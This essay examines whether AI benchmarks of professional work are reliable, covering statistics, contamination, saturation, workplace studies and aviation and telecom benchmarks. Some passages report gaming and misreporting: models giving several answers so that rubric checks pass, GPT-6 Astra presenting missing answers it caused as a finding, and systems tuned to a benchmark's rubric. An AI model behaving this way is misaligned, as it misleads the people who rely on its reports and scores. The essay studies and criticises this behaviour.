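| 0.2 | 2.6 | 762 | ±3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 5 | 396 | ±4.9 points |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 268 | ±6.0 points |
| 1 | 9 | 220 | ±6.6 points |

The experts' 71% agreement implies a ρ of roughly 0.4 for two verdicts on the same output, so 0.5 may be a little high. The formula also simplifies, since two verdicts on one output probably agree more often than verdicts on different outputs.

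The problem is worse for single occupations. Each has five public tasks, or 45 comparisons. With a ρ of 0.5, these are equivalent to nine independent results, so a win rate of 50% would have an interval of about ±33 points. Patwardhan and colleagues chart win rates for all 44 occupations, but the rates are too imprecise to show which occupation's work a model does best.

Miller measured how grouping questions by passage affects a score's standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, ignoring the grouping gave a standard error of 0.44, and accounting for it gave 1.34, three times as much. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

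APEX-Agents has a similar structure. According to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* page, its 240 tasks belong to 31 "worlds", each a fictional project with its own files and emails. Misreading a project's main spreadsheet may cause an agent to fail several tasks. Mercor's bootstrap draws tasks one at a time, as if independent. If ρ within a world were only 0.1, again an illustrative value, Sonnet's interval would widen from ±4.7 to about ±6.1.

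### Long tasks mean few tasks

Realistic tasks take experts a long time to write, so benchmarks built from them tend to be small. The table shows the number of tasks in each of five benchmarks that Mercor runs, and the interval for a model that scores 50% with one attempt per task.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions | 12,032 | ±0.9 points |
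| Harvey LAB | Legal documents | 1,749 | ±2.3 points |
| APEX-Agents | Projects in banking, consulting and law | 240 | ±6.3 points |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting work products | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long technical jobs | 66 | ±12.1 points |

Harvey LAB shows that a company can pay for many long tasks. But Vals AI's ranking uses only 120 private tasks, and its top score of 27.08% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 percentage points if each task counts as one attempt.

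Benchmark makers can calculate in advance how many tasks they need to detect a gap of a given size between two models' scores. In Miller's example, they need about 969 independent tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The example assumes that both models attempt the same tasks and that each model gets the same result every time it attempts a task. Agents' results vary between attempts, so a benchmark for them would need more tasks.

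An expert would need about 6,500 hours, or three working years, to complete 969 tasks at GDPval's average of 6.7 hours each. Nine expert reviews of each task, at $86 per review, would then cost about $750,000 per model. Grading APEX-Agents is cheaper because a model does it. But with a correlation of 0.5, the benchmark would need about 2,800 tasks to detect a real 2-point gap reliably, nearly 12 times as many as it has.

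Benchmark makers therefore have to choose between a few realistic tasks and many simple ones. A small benchmark can still show that one model is far ahead of another, but its makers should not use it to rank models that are two points apart.

### How often benchmark makers use statistics

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also found that 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, 32.4% included a human baseline, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

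Some weaknesses arise in a benchmark's design, before any testing. About a fifth of the articles did not define the ability they measured, and almost half of the definitions in the rest were open to dispute. Only 17.1% of the articles chose any of their tasks at random, and at least 27.0% took some from easily available data.

These percentages come from conference articles published between 2018 and 2024. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own, such as many in law and finance. Some of these do better, such as PRBench, which repeats each test three times and reports 95% intervals. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.524 over 46 papers), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

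An interval is most useful when the makers decide in advance what it must show. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, originally set a threshold of 90%. Models would be judged to have passed only if the leading model's whole interval was above the threshold, and to have failed only if it was all below. But the makers raised the threshold to 95% after seeing results, which removes much of the benefit of fixing a rule in advance.

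### When training data contains the test

Intervals measure chance variation, so they don't correct for a model having already seen the questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a small model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire maths and science benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean copy. On two of the six, the contaminated copy also beat a copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

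Deliberate copying on that scale is extreme, but leaks also happen without it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have not yet had the final training that turns them into assistants, on 20 benchmarks. Some models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. A developer who builds on a public base model may therefore inherit the leak.

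The usual defence is a held-out set of tasks, kept private so that models can't train on them. PRBench has one for monitoring contamination, alongside its 1,100 public tasks. Financial Touchstone, a test of questions about annual reports, was kept entirely private until publication. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) also compares models whose training data ended at different dates, to look for remaining leaks.

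Mercor publishes all 240 tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1 with their model answers, under a licence that forbids anyone to train on them. Outsiders can check the tasks, but only the licence keeps them out of training data.

### What a gap between public and private scores means

Mercor has also written private additions to several public benchmarks, including GDPval. Its extension of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, has 100 new tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the public questions and 73.0% on the new ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 85.8% to 48.2%. Mercor reports that Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 83.5% to 47.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

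New tasks may be harder, so contamination may not explain all of this. Benchek and colleagues published 100 tasks and kept 400 private at the same time, before any model could have trained on either set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.2% on the private tasks and 47.0% on the published ones. Across ten models, the difference between the two sets ranged from −1.2 to 11.9 points. Scores on two sets of tasks by the same company can therefore differ by 10 points for some models and not for others, even without a leak.

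Other benchmarks show almost no gap between public and private scores. *GIM* (2026), which tests combinations of mental skills, compared 47 model configurations on its public and private tasks and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of results. On *AusClinBench*, models scored 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 private ones. Its makers conclude only that the public questions are not easier, and note that the comparison does not test for contamination.

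A better test would compare a model's scores on old and new tasks shown to be equally difficult, for example by having professionals do both sets. If one model scored much lower on the new tasks, while others that had matched it on the old tasks did not, that would be strong evidence of a leak.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) studies saturation using published scores for 34 models from ten developers.

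The ranking of three models on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, depends on which questions are used. On the public questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96.4%, GPT-6 Astra 95.8% and Muse Spark 1.1 95.2%. On Mercor's 150 new questions the order is reversed, with Muse Spark 1.1 at 86.4%, GPT-6 Astra at 85.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 84.7%. The public set has 5,000 questions, enough to detect small differences, but when scores are this close to 100%, a one-point difference may reflect a few badly written questions. The new set is harder, but each model's score has a confidence interval of more than ±5 points, so the order could easily be due to chance.

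Faulty tasks make saturation arrive early, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, because the last few points may be impossible to earn honestly.

Benchmark makers often replace the tasks, which makes new scores hard to compare with older ones. The top score on APEX-Agents rose from 24.0% in January 2026 to 82.4% later that year. In between, Mercor halved the number of tasks, rewrote unclear ones and changed the grader, and it acknowledges that clearer tasks raised scores. The two figures therefore don't show how much the models improved.

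### Models tuned to the rubric

A model can score higher by fitting its answers to how a benchmark awards marks, even on tasks it hasn't seen. In July 2026, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues found that models were giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer, which they call "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026). Each criterion checked only whether the right answer was present, so a response that also contained wrong ones still passed. A banker who submitted a valuation with both the median and the mean and left the client to choose would not be doing the job.

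They told agents not to do this and trained a new grader to give such answers zero on the affected criterion. Some older models lost more than 20% of their score. The new grader also rejected correct answers more often, with an error rate of 8.0% instead of 5.3% on 354 test criteria. If these errors were independent across criteria, a perfect agent would pass only about 72% of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4%, so the errors must be rarer in ordinary use or concentrated in a few tasks.

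Public rubrics also let developers train directly for the test. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (November 2026) reported that its system, which adapts an open model to a particular benchmark, scored 66.0% on PRBench. The original model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 48.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4%. The standard errors are about 1.1 points, so chance can't explain the gain.

Noeri, which sells such systems, says its gains hold on tasks the models have never seen. That makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the rubrics for unseen tasks from the same benchmark are still written to the same instructions. A system could learn that PRBench rewards disclosing risks and showing each step, and do both every time, whether or not the client needs them. Lawyers and financial advisers would have to compare the two models' answers without seeing the rubric to find out whether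 the advice had improved.

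## Whether scores predict performance at work

A company that picks a model by its benchmark score assumes that a higher-scoring model will do better at the company's own work. Benchmark makers encourage this assumption. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan described GDPval as a way to measure "how our models perform in the real world".

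The best test would be to give similar workplaces models with different scores and compare the workplaces' output over several months. Existing studies are smaller and less direct, and they seem to conflict. In one, models easily beat licensed accountants, while in another no model met the standard a research group sets for its own staff.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model got about as much context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI marked the results on the criteria it would apply to an employee's work, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could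 safely hand that task to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average score of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count that as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected all of the models' work or sent it back for changes. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and may have earned their marks on the easier criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart crammed with information, while a staff designer's version was simple.

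A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would be poor graders of such work.

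The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2. A buyer relying on the index would have expected work of similar quality from both models. The index was a better guide in October, when Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were only three points apart on it and tied on Epoch AI's tasks.

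Models with similar totals can have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in maths but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The index isn't an industry benchmark, so the mismatch is stronger evidence against general scores than against professional ones. But GDPx, which consists of professional tasks, doesn't match Epoch AI's results either, since Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2.

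Chance could account for some of this. Suppose the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average gap would be 25 ÷ √11, or 7.5 points. With so few tasks, the 95% interval would extend about 17 points to each side, so a 17-point lead would be barely distinguishable from no lead.

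The finding that every model fell short is firmer, but it depends on a demanding standard. Epoch AI's 100% is the mark for finished work, not the average score of its employees' first attempts, and a new employee would normally get comments and a second try. In a similar METR finding on software, maintainers approved only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already accepted. Epoch AI also chose the tasks, set the standard and graded the results, and the jobs were those of its own staff.

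### Accountants on accounting tasks

Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants to work through four scenarios simplified from its APEX-Accounting benchmark (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). Each scenario was a month-end close, in which a company settles its accounts for the month. The accountant had to find the right numbers in the company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

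The accountants scored about 37% on average, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Models overtook the accountants only recently. GPT-4o scored near 0%, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Some cheaper models still score below the accountants. Mercor had designed the study to measure how much AI helps an accountant, but an accountant can't improve on the score of a model that gets 100% alone.

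Accountants like these help companies close their books every month, and Barton gives several reasons why they still scored low. The tasks came from a benchmark designed to make models fail. Their requirements were realistic but hard to spot and built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin the whole score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company, whereas someone doing their tenth close for the same employer would know where to look.

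The task writers had predicted 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one, so the result was close to what they expected. Mercor calls the participants junior, although they averaged about five and a half years' experience. The study is good evidence that models beat such accountants at searching unfamiliar files and following detailed instructions exactly, but much weaker evidence about how they compare in a normal month-end close.

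Claude Opus 5's perfect score covers 20 attempts at only four scenarios. A model that failed 14% of attempts would still get 20 right in a row about one time in 20. Another scenario, from a company with different records, might also be harder than these four.

Barton puts the cost of each criterion met at $0.21 for Claude Opus 5 and $10.35 for an accountant paid the US median wage, 49 times as much. Much of that difference comes from the accountants' mistakes. If the 37% is the share of criteria they met, accountants who met every criterion in the same time would have cost about $3.83 per criterion, or 18 times as much as the model. The comparison also leaves out the cost of a person checking the model's table.

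Mercor sells benchmark tasks, so it has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It also lists Google and Cognition, which both develop AI products, as partners on other benchmarks. Barton argues that benchmarks should increasingly measure work that was previously impossible or too expensive for people, and notes that some tasks already take many experts tens of hours to build. Mercor would profit from a market for such tasks. But Barton states the study's limits clearly, and Mercor considered not publishing it for fear of misinterpretation. The result would be more convincing if independent researchers repeated the study with accountants who knew the company's books.

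### Slow productivity growth

Barton starts by noting that benchmark scores have risen sharply while AI seems to add little, if anything, to productivity growth in US statistics. This can happen even if the scores are accurate. Suppose tasks like Mercor's take up 20% of an accountant's hours, a model does them all, and checking its work takes a quarter of the time saved. The accountant then saves 15% of their hours and can produce about 18% more in the same week. The effect on the national figures would be far smaller, because accountants are a small part of the workforce and many would not be using the model yet.

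Hong and colleagues add that partly correct output may save people very little work. If a report meets 65% of the criteria, a person still has to find the 35% it misses and correct the report. On this view, gains appear one task at a time, when a model does a task well enough that people stop redoing its work. A benchmark average can rise steadily for a long time before many tasks reach that point.

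This is a plausible explanation, but slow productivity growth doesn't show which scores are misleading. Companies may also be slow to reorganise their work around a new tool, and that could happen even if every benchmark were perfect.

### Freelance projects and office documents

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both compare a model's work with a professional's, but their results have been very different. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared them and APEX-Agents in February:

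| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Projects that clients had paid for | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Typical output | Images, 3D models, video, audio | Office documents | Text answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Graded by | People, against a professional's work | People, against a professional's work | A model, with a rubric |
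| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval, winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71%, but won only 50% and tied 21%. Scores have since risen, and in Mercor's later tests Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on GDPval's public tasks.

Fable 5 later scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, or 38 of the 240 projects, with a 95% interval of about ±4.6 points. The Decoder gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best rate is probably higher now.

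The type of work probably explains much of the difference. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that people can judge by looking or listening, so most of them involve design, animation, architecture or sound. One project, which took a freelancer 60 hours, requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another requires an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments. Models have been weaker at this kind of work than at writing, and they often have to operate graphics software to do it. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and the outputs are typically Word, Excel and similar files.

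Project length is a less likely explanation for the low scores. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index don't fall as projects get longer, though Brand and Burnham had earlier suggested that scores were low partly because the projects take people longer. A model may be unable to transcribe music that a musician can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes a program that would take a developer all day.

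Scores also depend on the agents' set-up. In the first tests of the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The researchers later extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. For the newest results, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, while clients had paid freelancers an average of $600. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better set-up.

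These projects are also hard to judge. In one, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the flaws.

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the judging with an agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted it until its acceptance rate on four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On newer models it was far too generous:

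| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. That may be enough for a developer tracking progress, but an employer needs to know how much of the work someone will have to redo, so a rate two or three times too high could be an expensive mistake.

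GDPval's high rate also has some weaknesses. Over half its tasks depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% are written as of a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is probably easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index gives the model one complete request and one chance to deliver. Brand and Burnham consider this more realistic for freelance projects than for office work, since clients and freelancers usually share little context. But a freelancer can still send the client a draft and ask for feedback. The human evaluators are also not the clients, but are told to judge as a reasonable client would. A design studio would learn more from the Remote Labor Index and an insurance office from GDPval. Neither benchmark's rate is an estimate of how much of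 the economy's work AI can do.

### Business use and benchmark gains

OpenAI can also see which models its customers choose. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar studied customers on two business plans around the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports the study's finding that, between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active user to OpenAI's strongest models rose 3.5-fold, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold.

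Mokski and Sarkar then compared 19 departments, such as engineering and sales. In departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, the strongest models' share of use tended to grow faster, with a correlation of 0.34. They conclude that benchmarks may help forecast usage but don't capture everything that influences it.

The correlation of 0.34 is weak, with differences in benchmark gains accounting for about 12% of the variation in usage growth (0.34²). With only 19 departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69 if each department is treated as independent, so the true correlation could be zero. The figure also covers only one of the three model releases.

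Usage data have an advantage over rubrics because they come from people doing real work. If people send more of that work to a better model, they probably find the model useful, or at least expect to. But a request doesn't show whether the answer was right or saved any time, and a user may send three requests because the first two failed. Training, a higher usage limit or a change of default model could also raise usage. A department that rarely used the strongest models at first can show rapid proportional growth from a small increase in use.

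OpenAI made the models, the benchmark and the product that produced the data, and outsiders can't check the usage records. Fortune (2026) reported in August that earlier OpenAI research had found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. Revenue per employee is a crude measure, since it differs greatly between a supermarket and a software company, for example. Still, using AI doesn't necessarily bring a benefit. CLEAR's correlation of 0.83 has a similar limit, because it was with experts' opinions and not with results in production.

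A randomized experiment can separate the effect of a model from the habits of the people who choose it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

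The pilot used one task, with a result that a computer can time, and no benchmark scores. It compared two models with each other instead of with no AI. But the method measures people and models working together, as they would in most offices. Two models provide only one comparison. If researchers repeated the pilot with ten or more models on several kinds of work, they could check whether the models with higher benchmark scores also gave larger speed-ups.

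### Tasks, office work and whole jobs

In the accountant study, Claude Opus 5 completed four month-end scenarios without an error. Showing that it could do month-end closes in a real accounts department would require more evidence, and showing that it could replace an accountant would require more still.

To show that a model did the tasks, a benchmark needs sound tasks, sound grading and enough attempts. Claude Opus 5's 20 perfect attempts are good evidence that it can complete those four scenarios, whether or not they represent real work.

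In an office, a model doing such tasks also has to handle cases that nobody prepared for a test. A bank statement may be missing, two files may contain conflicting information, or a manager may change the request halfway through. The model must also be reliable enough that checking its work takes less time than doing it. Epoch AI's tasks come closer to these conditions than Mercor's because the models had the context a new employee would have and had to find what they needed themselves, but they couldn't ask questions.

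The most direct evidence comes from a basic charting task that Epoch AI dropped from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. The group now partly automates that step in its daily work, and its decision to use the output is stronger evidence than a score. However, this evidence covers one narrow task at one organisation, and the same model still failed at the more open-ended design work.

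A job consists of many tasks, and many of them never appear in a benchmark. The professor Ethan Mollick made this point about GDPval in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, listing teaching, research, writing, annual reports and supporting students as parts of a single job. In November 2026, he wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models were close to human experts on much computer-based work, but that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Among accountants' other tasks, Barton names talking to clients, asking the right questions and building up unwritten knowledge of a company.

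Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to change jobs before replacing them, with workers spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. To test whether a model could do an accountant's whole job, researchers would have to give it a client's books for several months and score how it handled missing records, figures the client disputed and changes in the tax rules.

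## Applying the same rules in new domains

Benchmarks cover accounting and data analysis but not most other occupations. For *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026), Mercor matched prompts from 29 benchmarks with the occupations and tasks in O\*NET. Only 208 of the 923 occupations had a task with at least five matching prompts.

The benchmarks cover few tasks even in these 208 occupations. They include 924 of O\*NET's 18,797 tasks, or 5%. That is an average of four or five tasks per occupation on the list, while the average occupation has about 20.

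| Job family | Occupations with coverage | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19 of 56 | 34% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |
| Ten manual and service families combined | 15 of 382 | 4% |

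The last row includes farming, construction, factory work, repair, transport, security and healthcare support. Six of the ten families have no coverage. Some of this gap is unavoidable because language models can't do physical work such as paving a road. The gaps in office work are more surprising. Benchmarks cover many of a lawyer's tasks but hardly any of those of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI. Mercor found that benchmarks are more likely to cover a task if workers in its occupation earn more in total, so they tend to miss smaller, middle-income office jobs.

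To make the map, Mercor had a language model tag each prompt with every O\*NET task it seemed to represent, and compared the tags with those of human experts on its own APEX benchmarks. Mercor followed the method of *AI Agents for Human Work*, which found that agent benchmarks focus on programming while 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere. Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage, but this figure relies on a model's estimates of how long each task takes.

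The choice of benchmarks also affects measured coverage. Mercor left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved and those that only ask questions, and it limited the number per job family. It acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, by an unknown amount. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the gaps, since they could lead to sales. The contrast between programming and repair work is too large for these choices to explain, but the exact percentages are provisional.

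### Aviation: testing what a model knows

Pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft mechanics all belong to the families in the last row. Aviation is still a promising field for benchmarks because it has detailed written procedures and licensed experts, and several teams have already tried to build them.

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) contains 300 multiple-choice questions. About half concern ground operations at airports, and most of the rest cover the rules of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best score, 82.7%, compared with an informal expert reference of about 95%. Stronger models have come out since.

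Pre-Flight only partly follows the rule about real work. People with experience in air traffic management, ground operations and commercial flying wrote the questions, but they drew them from manuals and regulations. In one question, the model has to identify the aircraft dispatcher as the person who must brief the captain on bad weather and faulty facilities. A benchmark of dispatchers' work would give the model the weather reports and airport notices for a particular flight and have it produce the briefing. Brooker and Hughes don't claim to test this. They restrict Pre-Flight to business uses that aren't critical to safety and warn that a high score doesn't make a model fit for deployment.

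Accuracy is the only measure, so a model gets no credit for naming the regulation it relied on. A random guess is right a fifth to a quarter of the time. Since the questions already have stored answers, Brooker and Hughes could easily add a penalty for wrong answers, as AA-Omniscience does, to show which models decline to answer instead of guessing.

Brooker and Hughes, who each have about 25 years in aviation, checked answers against the source documents, and another expert reviewed some of the questions. Many questions had no independent second review, and nobody calculated an agreement statistic. The 95% reference score comes from visitors to an exhibition stand who volunteered to answer some of the questions. This is weak evidence that experts would do better than models, and it can't serve as a human baseline. With 300 questions, the top score has an interval of about ±4.3 points, which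 is too wide to rank the four best models because they are within four points of one another.

The most useful part of Pre-Flight for other teams is how Brooker and Hughes found mistakes in their own answer key. They looked at the questions that nearly every model failed. On two of them, including the one about the captain's briefing, almost all the models had chosen the same option, which matched the regulation better than the recorded answer did. Brooker and Hughes corrected both answers, and then all but one of the models got those questions right. They also flagged a few more questions for experts to recheck.

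This check takes almost no effort, but agreement among models doesn't prove them right. On another question, nearly every model put a safety cone at each wingtip of a parked aircraft. That is common practice, but the source manual requires a cone under the tail. The check also finds only errors that lower scores. If a recorded answer repeats a misconception that the models share, they will all pass and the error will go unnoticed.

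Four of the US questions refer to an FAA figure that the prompt doesn't include. Brooker and Hughes kept them as very hard tests of whether a model can work out what the figure shows. A person would normally have the figure, so these questions would be better left out or supplied with it.

### Aviation: testing what a model does

The FAA and MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation, developed the Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE). MITRE (2025) describes it as a tool that airlines and researchers can run on their own machines, with their own data. ALUE's tasks include finding an aircraft's registration number in a document, spotting hazards, labelling parts of air traffic control conversations and summarising incident narratives. These are small steps that someone could plausibly hand to software.

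ALUE also measures more than accuracy. To score a summary, a model grader splits it into separate claims and checks them. Suppose a summary makes five claims, four of them right, and the reference contains eight. Precision, the share of the summary's claims that are right, is 80%, and recall, the share of the reference's claims that the summary covers, is 50%. An airline worried about invented details would look at precision, and one worried about missed hazards would look at recall. MITRE plans to add tasks that require reading charts or looking up flap and thrust settings in a manual.

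An airline that tests models on its own incident reports gets more relevant results than a public benchmark can provide, but nobody outside the airline can check those results or compare them with another airline's.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *PilotBench* from about 38 hours of real flights, which they recorded in two types of light aircraft and cut into 708 segments. A model reads recent instrument data and predicts the aircraft's next position and attitude (its angle in the air). An avionics engineer who had also worked as a safety auditor reviewed every segment, and the labels for the phases of flight reached a kappa of 0.93.

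The task used real data but did not reflect real work, because pilots don't write down forecasts of their next instrument reading. Specialised forecasting programs also do it better than language models. One had an average error of 7.01, while the language models in the same comparison had errors between 11.28 and 13.59.

PilotBench shows how a combined score can hide a failure in one of its parts. Wu and colleagues describe the score as 60% numerical accuracy and 40% instruction following and safety. In the formula, the 40% depends on whether the answer has every field, valid values and the right format. Only validity could reflect safety, and it is worth 12 points out of 100. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave valid values 0.7% of the time but earned 70% of the marks for instruction following and safety because it filled in every field in the right format.

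Wu and colleagues also equate a total score of 90 or more with RNP 0.1, a navigation standard that requires an aircraft to stay within a tenth of a nautical mile of its planned path. A model can earn 40 points without predicting anything accurately, so the comparison has little basis.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a pilot's job. It turns the emergency procedures in the handbooks of two light aircraft, a Cessna and a Piper, into 73 tasks in a simulated cockpit. The model acts as the pilot who monitors the systems while someone else flies. It reads instruments and sets switches, and the simulator changes hidden conditions, such as whether a fire is burning, only when the model has taken the right steps. Each of the 259 safety constraints comes from a handbook clause.

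A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal without breaking a constraint, and putting a switch back later doesn't cancel the violation. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 12 models, succeeding in 72.6% of runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4% of the tasks.

In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery on during an electrical fire, so the fire never went out. The model checked the warning five times afterwards, and it was still showing each time. The model assumed the warning might stay on until it reset the systems, then opened the cabin vents and restored power.

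The safety gate lowered the combined success rate only from 39.7% to 39.0%, because just 20 of the 2,628 runs reached every goal but broke a constraint. Most failed runs achieved the critical goals but left some other part of the procedure undone. Models often omitted a step they had carried out in another run of the same task.

This benchmark also suggests that a knowledge test like Pre-Flight may be a poor guide to how well a model performs in the cockpit. Six of the models answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions about aviation. They got between 74.4% and 89.2% right, but their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12.3% to 58.9%, and the models ranked differently on the two measures. Qwen3.5-397B was about as accurate as DeepSeek V4 Pro on the questions, but it succeeded in 18.7% of cockpit runs, compared with 46.1% for DeepSeek. This evidence is limited because it covers only six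 models and Claude wrote the first drafts of the questions.

Unlike pilots, the models had no handbook or checklist to consult. The low scores therefore partly reflect how much the models had memorized about two particular aircraft. Repeating the test with the handbook available would show how much this affected the scores.

### Telecoms: scoring the evidence as well as the answer

When a network fails, an engineer sends commands to routers and switches and uses the output to work out which device is at fault. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai et al., 2026) tests this work with 234 tasks built from real faults, with sensitive details removed. Most of the researchers work for Huawei, which makes network equipment, but the tasks also involve devices from Cisco and H3C. The agent can send commands as an engineer would, and a program replays the output recorded from the real devices.

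CTBench follows the rule on expert review more closely than any of the aviation benchmarks. Fifteen experts, each with about 20 years' experience, wrote 359 candidate tasks. Other experts then solved each task without seeing the answer, and writers and solvers had to agree that the task was solvable and its answer complete. The team discarded 125 of the candidates, revised 154 and kept only 80 unchanged.

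The benchmark scores the final answer and the evidence behind it separately. In 126 tasks the agent must find the cause of a fault, and in 108 it must reconstruct the route that data takes through the network. The evidence score is the share of the experts' diagnostic commands that the agent ran on the right device.

| Agent | Fault fully diagnosed | Evidence for faults | Route fully correct | Evidence for routes |
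|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 51.6% | 88.0% | 55.8% |
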